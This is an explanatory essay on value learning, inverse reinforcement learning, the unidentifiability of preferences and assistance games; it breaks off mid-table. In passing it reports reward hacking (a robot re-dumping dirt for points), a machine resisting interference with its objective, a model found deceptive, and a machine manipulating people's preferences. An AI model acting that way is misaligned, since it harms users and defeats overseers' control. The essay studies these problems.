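# Value learning and assistance games as responses to the outer alignment problem

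## Inferring the objective instead of writing it down

Value learning is any method by which a machine infers what people want from what they do and say, instead of working from an objective its designers finished in advance. Researchers proposed it as an answer to the outer alignment problem, which is that the objective written into an AI system may not be what its designers want. The two main tools are inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from around 2000 for inferring an agent's goals from its actions, and the assistance game, a 2016 model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Much of the work comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general case for it.

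The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The algorithm takes the designer's reward function as given and searches for the optimal policy, the one that collects the most total reward over time (later rewards usually count slightly less).

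Outer alignment is the match between the objective that designers train or tell a system to pursue and what they want. Inner alignment is the separate question of whether the trained system adopts that objective or picks up some other goal that happened to score well in training.

### The trouble with a written objective

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The designers of a vacuum robot want a clean floor, so they reward the action of cleaning up dirt. Suppose the room has ten patches of dirt and each clean-up earns one point. Cleaning each patch once earns ten points. A robot that dumps the dirt back on the carpet and cleans it up again keeps earning points for as long as its battery lasts, so dumping is part of the optimal policy, and an algorithm that finds this policy is working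 correctly.

A designer can patch this case by rewarding the clean floor instead of the act of cleaning. But a machine can then earn the full reward by locking the family out of the room. Each patch covers a failure that someone has already thought of, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding failures that nobody has anticipated.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the approach that leads to this problem the "standard model" of AI. Under this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". A route planner with a cost function to minimise fits the model, as do a reinforcement learner with a reward to maximise and large parts of economics, statistics and control theory. Russell thinks the definition is fine for people, who are entitled to their own objectives, but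 that applying it to machines was a mistake.

He had made the argument at book length in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that the website AI and Faith quotes, he says the standard model works if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. A Go program meets both conditions, since the rules define winning and the programmer can start another game. A system that recommends medical treatments meets neither very well. Patients, families, doctors and insurers all have preferences that bear on the choice, and nobody can list them beforehand. Greater capability makes the problem worse, because a more capable machine with a fixed objective will act in advance to prevent anything from interfering with that objective.

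Russell's replacement consists of three principles. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences; it is at first uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate evidence about them. The principles resemble Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but as the essay *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* points out, they are guidance for the people who build machines rather than rules to program into them.

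The second principle matters most, but it separates Russell's model from the standard one only when the machine can learn about preferences while it is running. Russell grants that if nothing can resolve the machine's uncertainty, it can maximise the average of the possible objectives, weighted by probability, much as in the standard model. Suppose a machine must serve a guest either tea or coffee, where the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If it knows nothing about the guest's preference and can learn nothing, each drink is worth 0.5 on average, so it may as well pick either. If it can first find out which drink the guest prefers, it can expect a value of 1, but a machine that had settled on the average would have no reason to find out.

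Russell interprets "behaviour" in the third principle broadly, to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, and the artefacts and social structures that people leave around them. He still held this view in September 2026, when he said on a podcast that by choosing we are "providing evidence about what we want the future to be like" (quoted in *Lessons from Stuart Russell*).

AAAI, the main American association for AI research, has officially recognized the proposal. Its award citation, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), credits Russell with dropping an assumption the field had held since the 1950s and calls that assumption untenable in the open-ended world.

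In October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model that tests had shown to be deceptive, Russell gave the interview behind The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of it, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called perfect alignment unattainable and said he regretted having introduced the term in 2014. He complained that people now picture a machine that knows exactly what we want, and think of alignment as a job one does only once. This is less of a change in his position than it sounds. In an earlier interview, HIIT's *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, he had already said that AI systems will never fully understand everyone's preferences and will always operate under uncertainty, and that a machine that knows this about itself will be cautious and ask permission. If anything,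 he has strengthened the second principle from "at first uncertain" to something close to "always uncertain".

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the oldest formal method for inferring preferences from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem of extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. As Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the name now covers both this problem and the class of methods for solving it.

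In the simplest form of this inference, the machine records what the person does in each situation. It uses a model of how actions change the world to work out what would have happened had the person acted differently. It assumes that the person acted optimally, and searches for reward functions under which the recorded actions are at least as good as every alternative.

Far too many reward functions fit a person's observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns zero total reward under it, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person followed. No amount of observation can therefore rule it out.

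Throwing out the zero function by hand does not help much. The computer scientist Mario Martin, in his lecture slides on IRL, lists other changes to a reward function that leave the best behaviour where it was:

- Multiply every reward by 5. Every policy's total grows fivefold and the ranking stays the same.
- Give every situation the same constant reward. Every policy now earns the same total, so this is the zero function in another guise.
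- "Shape" the reward. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), and for each move from s to s′ add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a long run the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(starting situation) remains, which is the same whatever the person does.

Shaping poses the most difficulty because the potential function Φ can be anything. Two reward functions can assign very different rewards to a particular step and still lead to the same optimal behaviour.

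So an IRL method needs another criterion for choosing among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. The early methods, including Ng and Russell's, chose one under which that behaviour outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero function, under which the margin is zero, but it also commits the machine to a single answer, chosen by a rule of thumb that has no particular connection to what people want.

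Later methods made two changes. They began from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any observation, and they stopped assuming that people always choose the best option. In its place they put noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with errors that are random and rarer when more is at stake. The usual formula is

P(action | reward) ∝ exp(β × value)

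where "value" is the total reward that the person can expect after taking the action, and β is a number for how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person comes closer and closer to the perfect optimiser of the original definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the approach to two papers: Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put a prior on reward functions directly, and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) did so indirectly, by treating all courses of action as equally likely to begin with. A descendant of the second, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular formulation of the problem when Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their tutorial.

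### Tea or coffee

For example, a machine might observe a person choosing between tea and coffee. It considers two reward functions, one that assigns 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, and another that does the reverse. Each has a prior probability of 0.5, and β is 2.

The person picks tea. If the first reward function is the true one, the probability of that choice was e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. If the second is true, the choice was a mistake, with probability 1 / 8.39, or about 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since the priors were equal, the belief in "prefers tea" moves from 0.50 to 0.88.

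The next day the person picks tea again. Each choice of tea multiplies the odds by e², so they rise to e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the belief rises to 0.98. If the person picks coffee on the third day, the odds fall back to e² and the belief to 0.88. Under the original assumption of perfect choice, the first cup of tea would have ruled out the coffee-lover's reward function and the cup of coffee would have ruled out the tea-lover's, leaving the machine with no possible reward function.

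Assuming noisy rationality also means that evidence can count against the zero function, which would otherwise fit any behavior. A person who gets no reward from either drink would pick tea half the time, so the chance of ten teas in a row would be about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 28 in 100 for the tea-lover.

Some ambiguity remains. Adding the same constant to both drinks' rewards has no effect because it cancels in the formula. Doubling both rewards and halving β also has no effect, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares less but chooses carefully. The speed of learning also depends on β, which the designer picked. With β = 0.5 instead of 2, the first cup of tea would have moved the belief only to 0.62.

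A more serious limit of the formula is that it treats people's errors as random. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose. Noisy rationality can explain one such move as a slip, but it doesn't explain mistakes that people make systematically.

The machine in the example splits its probability between two reward functions, and could split it among a million, but it assigns none to the hypothesis that the person has no reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that uncertainty about which function a person has differs from uncertainty about whether there is one, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. Assuming that a reward function exists does little harm when the choice is between hot drinks, but it is much less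 safe when the choice is between a career and caring for a sick parent.

### Learned objectives in current systems

The form of learned objective now in wide use comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's ratings of its outputs. Most people who have used a learned objective have done so through a chatbot. Anca Dragan, one of Russell's co-authors on the 2016 paper, explains in her talk *Optimized Misalignment* that researchers turned to feedback because the reward function is in the person's head, where the machine cannot observe it, and what people do gives information about it.

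In the common version, a model produces two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. Engineers use many of these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual fitting rule is the tea formula with β set to 1. Under this rule, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)). Further training makes the first model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

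RLHF is a form of value learning and, like IRL, assumes that people are noisily rational. It follows Russell's second principle only in part, because engineers ask people for feedback when they don't know the reward, but then train the system to maximise the learned score as if it were the true reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes the related criticism that training for highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant.

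### Two flaws in plain IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two reasons why even a good version of IRL would not solve outer alignment if the system simply watched people, learned their reward function and acted on it.

One mistake is to have the machine adopt the reward function it infers as its own. A machine that watches someone in the morning will learn that coffee has a high reward for that person, and if it makes this mistake, it will want coffee itself. In theory the fix is simple: set the machine's objective as "maximise the reward of this person" and let it learn from observation what that reward is. Russell (2024) argues in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that practice has partly gone the other way. Developers train language models to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, so he thinks the models are likely to acquire those goals and pursue them on their own account.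 His example is the chatbot that tried to persuade a user to marry it. As with the coffee, the machine adopted a goal that is normal for a person.

The second flaw was harder to find and is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though no machine were present, but someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making. The beans are already in the grinder and the pot never stays on the hotplate too long, so an onlooker doesn't learn where the spare coffee is or what happens when the pot burns. A person who wanted the machine's help later would slow down, explain the steps, open the cupboard to show the spare packet, and let the machine try making coffee even if the result was undrinkable. A machine using plain IRL would take opening the cupboard as evidence that the person values doing so for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the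 assistance game to allow for this kind of teaching.

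## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Teaching helps only if the machine interprets the lesson correctly, which depends on its human model, the assumption it makes about how a person's actions depend on what the person wants. The usual model, noisy rationality, leaves out systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine cannot fill this gap from behaviour alone, because behaviour does not determine both what people want and which mistakes they make.

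### The planner and the reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function contains everything the person wants. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. Together they produce the person's policy, π = p(R). To make the machine's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that it already has the person's full policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, and only has to split π back into a planner and a reward function.

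Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy is enough to prove this. So even perfect knowledge of what a person does doesn't rule out any reward function.

Watching the person in more environments helps with the basic ambiguity of IRL, such as shaping, but not if the machine assumes nothing about the planner. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that if a perfectly rational person acts in enough different environments, a machine can identify the reward function except for its scale and an added constant. This works because rationality ties the person's actions to their rewards, so each new environment gives more evidence about those rewards. Without an assumption about the planner, there is no such tie. Behaviour across many environments is just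 a longer policy, and a planner that ignores its input can produce that policy whatever the reward function is.

The possible losses are large. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. Drawing on a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst regret possible under some reward function that observation has not ruled out.

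### Cake every evening

Suppose a person has cake and fruit in the kitchen and eats the cake every evening. At least four readings fit.

| Reading | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the food with the higher reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards are |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Takes the food with the lower reward |
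| Impulsive fruit-lover | 0 | 1 | Takes whatever is most tempting at the time |

Suppose the machine concludes that the person is a cake-lover and starts serving cake, which it scores at 1 point an evening. If the person is really a contrarian, each serving is worth −1, whereas fruit would have been worth 0. After 30 evenings, the machine has recorded 30 points of benefit but done 30 points of harm. The person keeps eating the cake, so nothing corrects the mistake.

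The evenings fit the contrarian and the impulsive fruit-lover equally well. We find the contrarian less plausible because of what we already believe about people. Asking the person doesn't get around the problem, because speech is also behaviour that the planner produces, and a thorough enough contrarian would say that they love cake.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule fails for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

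Take any planner and reward function that fit the policy. Applying one to the other gives the policy, so a program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to output the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because short programs can build them from the policy:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always returns the policy (the creature of habit);
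- a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the same pair with both signs reversed (the contrarian).

In the kitchen example, the pair that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does is the cake-lover, which seems sensible enough. Over a whole life, the same pair isn't sensible, because it implies that the person wants to do everything exactly as they do it, including missing trains and losing chess games.

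Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the complexity of all three pairs is within a constant c of that of the simplest pair that fits (Proposition 7). They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any fitting pair gives another fitting pair whose complexity differs by at most c (Proposition 8). They define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Even if the machine found the sensible reading, one in which the person wants the opposite of everything would fit the same behaviour and be about as simple.

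Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the steps that build these pairs add at most c to the length of a program. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible reading and every other reading takes millions of symbols, and no agreed definition excludes such languages. In ordinary languages, however, reversing a sign or searching for the highest reward takes very little code. Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. The degenerate pairs still do well if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not a mixture that treats the person as acting from habit in half of all situations and as wanting to do exactly what they do in the other half.

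The proofs don't establish whether the sensible reading is also close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't (Conjecture 9). One of their reasons is that a sensible reading has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake. Many have tried to find a simple method for separating wants from errors, but nobody has succeeded.

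These are good reasons to think that the sensible reading is complicated. The conjecture also requires it to be complicated even compared with the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which is itself complicated. If brains really do work by combining wants with a flawed planner, the shortest program might do the same, and the sensible reading would then be only slightly more complicated. We don't know whether this is the case. Proposition 8 holds either way, and a difference of a few symbols of code is weak grounds for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

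### Supplying the missing assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, assuming that people do not reliably act against their own wants would rule out the contrarian. Assuming that what someone resolves in the morning counts for more than what they grab at night would favour the impulsive fruit-lover, if the person makes such resolutions.

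Looking inside the person's head might also help, but only if we knew how to interpret what we saw. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. We could tell them apart if we knew whether she was judging by the cards or by Bob's manner. To find that out from her brain, we would need to know which signals stand for the cards and which for Bob.

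In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how much a machine can learn about biases from data. They simulated twelve people moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some of these people were rational and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the twelve also chose with some randomness. A neural network modelled how the simulated people planned. The researchers scored the machine by the share of the maximum reward it would earn by acting on the reward function it had inferred.

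Assuming perfect rationality earned 67% on average, and assuming noisy rationality earned 80%. Learning the planner earned 90% when the network first saw behaviour on grids with known rewards, and 86% when it had no known rewards but started out imitating a rational planner. Without that rational start, the score fell to 3%, so the single normative assumption that people are roughly rational added more than 80 points. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, the version that scored 3% predicted 72% of a rational person's moves, against 64% for the version with the rational start. It had learned to predict the person's behaviour while learning almost nothing about what the person wanted, as Theorem 1 would lead us to expect.

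*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) left out the planner and trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. On the same grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. In a harder test, a robot had to pick up an object and place it, and the network was given only gestures towards the goal. Robots trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true one. However, the method needs many examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, from people who err in the same ways as those it will be used on later. These examples are easy to produce in a simulator, but with real people someone has to decide what each of them wanted, which requires normative assumptions.

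Language models might supply some of those judgements, since their training text includes many people explaining and criticising each other's choices. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how likely it was that each choice in a set of ratings came from a known bias. They set β lower for the more suspect choices, so that those choices counted for less in training. Their test questions had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and their simulated raters preferred the wrong one three times out of four. On the larger of two data sets, the model was right 42% of the time before any of this training, 2% after ordinary training on these ratings, and 68% after training with the adjusted β.

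The gain depended on how well the judge detected each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for four kinds on which it was close to guessing. The judge for this data set was a small model that got some kinds of bias backwards. The researchers solved this small-scale version of the contrarian problem by using 20 human-labelled examples of each kind to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdicts.

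I would not extend these results to choices such as whether to eat cake, because the test questions concern errors for which psychologists have an answer key, and there is no such key for whether someone should want dessert. Horter and colleagues themselves see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. Language models may also share people's mistaken assumptions about one another. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and other models of its generation with a large set of human decisions. The models overestimated how rational people are, as people do when judging each other.

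### When the human model is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that every realistic human model will contain errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. So it matters how quickly the inferred reward function gets worse as errors in the human model grow.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that tiny biases chosen by an adversary can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. They also found that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists,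 and that many of their results need a further technical condition that may not hold in practice.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. At 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. A machine that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about β by any amount and still recover the right ranking of policies. But if it is even slightly wrong about γ, the factor by which later rewards count for less, or about how actions change the world, the distance between the reward function it learns and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

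Shaping explains why small errors in γ matter. A machine that assumes γ = 0.90 treats a reward function and its shaped version as interchangeable, because the added terms cancel. If the person's true factor is 0.91, those terms no longer cancel. Each visit to a situation with Φ = 1,000 then leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points (before discounting), which is much larger than ordinary rewards of about 1. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, any error in γ, however small, can leave a remainder of this size.

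These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a machine that could rule out extreme values of Φ in advance might do much better, provided it did not also rule out the true value. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the person is slightly mistaken about the goal but still behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward function is close to the true one. The learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This result does not cover the impulsive fruit-lover, because their behaviour perfectly fits a cake-lover's reward function, which is far from the true one.

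*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating biased people as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing and keeping the prior. It also reports that a machine can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one if it models the irrationality correctly. For example, someone who takes the long way home to avoid the bakery shows that cake tempts them, but someone with perfect self-control would walk past without revealing whether they like cake.

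Getting the model right may take experiments. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a series of interventions with zero reward can identify confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, while passive observation cannot. The proof assumes that people update their beliefs honestly on distorted experience, so it too needs a normative assumption.

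### People without a fixed reward function

Most of this work assumes that a person has one reward function, which stays the same while the machine tries to infer it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a related assumption, that the person's policy never changes, to allow for someone who is still learning.

*The Specification Trap* raises a more fundamental objection, that people whose values have no common measure have no reward function to find. Even if a designer keeps several scores and leaves some outcomes unranked, the machine still has to act, so it must weigh the scores against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. The meaning of a value can also change as people use the machine. Suppose designers define consent as explicit approval, and users then grow so attached to an assistant that they approve things they would once have refused.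 Their approval still meets the definition, but the definition no longer captures what made consent matter.

A machine that can influence preferences may have a reason to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can happen even when the machine is nearly certain of what the person wants. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10. Creating a craving that is easy to satisfy would be worth 100 if the craving counts as what the person really wants, and 9.5 if only the original wants count. If the machine gives the craving a 1% chance of counting, creating it has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the machine creates it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. All of them either lead to undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious.

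The best reply is that value learning needs only a reward function that is accurate enough for the task at hand and that the machine keeps revising. Someone's taste in desserts may change over the years without making much difference to tonight's dinner. *The Specification Trap* accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for narrow tools that people monitor, and that continual updating is an improvement. It still objects that the machine pursues a fixed target between updates, and that the machine's own actions may be making that target obsolete.

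I find the reply convincing for a machine that serves dinner, but much less so for one that talks to millions of people every day and affects what they will want next year. Even the dinner machine might serve fruit to a cake-lover for a year, and the person might come to prefer fruit. Serving fruit was then wrong by the old preferences and right by the new ones. Someone has to decide which preferences should prevail, and the person's behaviour before and after the change cannot settle it.

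## Assistance games and how they are solved

An assistance game gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning appears among the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the two players act;
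- a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants;
- one reward function, R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ), which both players share;
- a common prior, the probability that both players give to each starting state and each value of θ;
- the factor γ, by which later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ, and only the person sees θ. In each round both players see the state, act, and observe what the other did. Both earn the same reward, but the machine's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

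Alan Fern and colleagues had already published a similar model in 2014, in which a machine helps someone whose goal it cannot see. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, whose behavior the machine has to predict. The assistance game makes the person a second player, who can choose an action because of what the machine will learn from it.

### What the machine has to remember

When two players hold private information, finding their best joint plan is usually extremely hard, because each must allow for everything the other might have seen. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper shows that the game can therefore be reduced to a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent cannot fully see the state of the world. It keeps a belief (a probability for each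 possible state), updates it after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players but doesn't know θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ. The coordinator then sees the person's action and works out which values of θ are consistent with it. The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ, so a game with 100 world states and 20 possible values of θ becomes a POMDP with 2,000 hidden states.

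It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine doesn't need to store the rest of the history.

The POMDP may still be very hard to solve, since the coordinator has to choose among complete rules for how the person acts. Real people also don't take instructions from a coordinator, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players in this way is infeasible. Researchers who build working systems usually fix a model of the human first and then solve the machine's resulting POMDP.

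### Paperclips and staples

The paper's example is a game with two turns. The person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A machine that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.25. It will get no more evidence, so its best policy is to act on that average (Theorem 2). By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. Their true value is 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, which brings the total with the person's two staples to 46.92.

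If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the machine now concludes that the person values both about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

Making one of each to teach the machine is better than making two staples once it leads to a higher total value. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The totals are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should switch to two paperclips above 51/92, or about 0.554. Someone who ignored the machine would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

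The machine has no reason to change its replies once it expects this. When it sees two staples, it now infers that θ averages about 0.22, so 90 staples are still the best reply. When it sees one of each, it infers that θ averages 0.5, which makes 50 of each worth 50 and 90 of one kind worth only 45. Plain IRL assumes that the expert ignores the machine, but here the person does better by taking the machine into account.

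Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the machine takes over from a random square for the second. Rewards depend on 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point of the grid, and the machine has to infer how much each one counts. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the machine learns little about anywhere else. The simulated teacher gives up some reward to follow a more informative path, which in the paper's illustration visits both good areas.

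Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the machine did better after teaching than after expert demonstrations, whether there were 3 features or 10. The machine ran the same IRL algorithm in both cases, so all of the gain came from the person's behaviour. However, the simulated teacher knew how the machine would interpret each path, which few real people know.

### Reading an action as a signal

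A machine may learn more if it considers that the person may be teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a shape made of four blocks. Two are already stacked, the person places the third, and the machine places the fourth. A squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the squat shape, but the machine gives it a probability of only 20%. The person places a block at the side. Under plain IRL, someone who wants the squat shape would always do this, and someone who wants the tall one would do it half the time. The machine's probability for the squat shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so it puts the last block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the person had put the third block on top, the machine would have finished the tall shape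 with a block at the side. Whenever the machine's initial probability for the squat shape is below one third, no move by the person leads to that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add one round of reasoning. Their machine predicts what a person would do if they knew a plain IRL machine was watching. Someone who wanted the tall shape would build upwards, since that rules out the squat one, so a side placement signals the squat shape. The machine therefore completes the squat shape after a side placement, whatever its prior.

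They prove that this one round is enough to find a best pair of policies for the whole game, provided that each goal has its own signal and that signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because teaching there reduces the person's reward by 0.02. The proof also assumes the person is close to perfectly rational. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about signals will place a block at the side half the time, and the machine will then build the wrong thing.

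### Learning over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person acts on a preference that may differ from the last one. The machine sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward.

With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. The algorithms let each player learn separately, without comparing all the pairs. The person's algorithm changes its policy rarely, and the machine's adapts quickly after each change. Over many rounds, their average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would make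 a large class of apparently hard problems easy.

The result has limited relevance to outer alignment because this machine observes the true reward after every round. In the 2016 game the machine never observes the reward, and value learning is needed because there is no trustworthy reward signal. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, and it does not cover preferences that change in response to what the machine does.

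### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals, usually on small grids. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and seven co-authors at Berkeley studied an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where a machine helps a person build a house from a blueprint that the machine cannot see. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point when either one does so incorrectly.

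A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the machine's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, uses both predictions to simulate possible futures and choose the machine's next action.

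With a simulated person, the machine built about 26% of the house, and the person's own building actions fell from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then each built one house several times under different conditions. They rated the machine's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a machine that imitated human assistants and 4.0 for an expert human player. They were impressed by how it handled corrections: after a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others of the same kind.

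The study had only sixteen participants. Because the experimenters assigned the blueprints, it tests whether a machine can infer a definite goal from someone's actions, but not how the machine would respond to a person who is still deciding what to build.

The result also depended on a good human model. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of which included a human assistant, and compared eight models of how people build. The table shows four of these models. Prediction error is higher when a model gives low probability to the moves people made. The last two columns show how much of a house each model completes alone.

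| Human model | Prediction error | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
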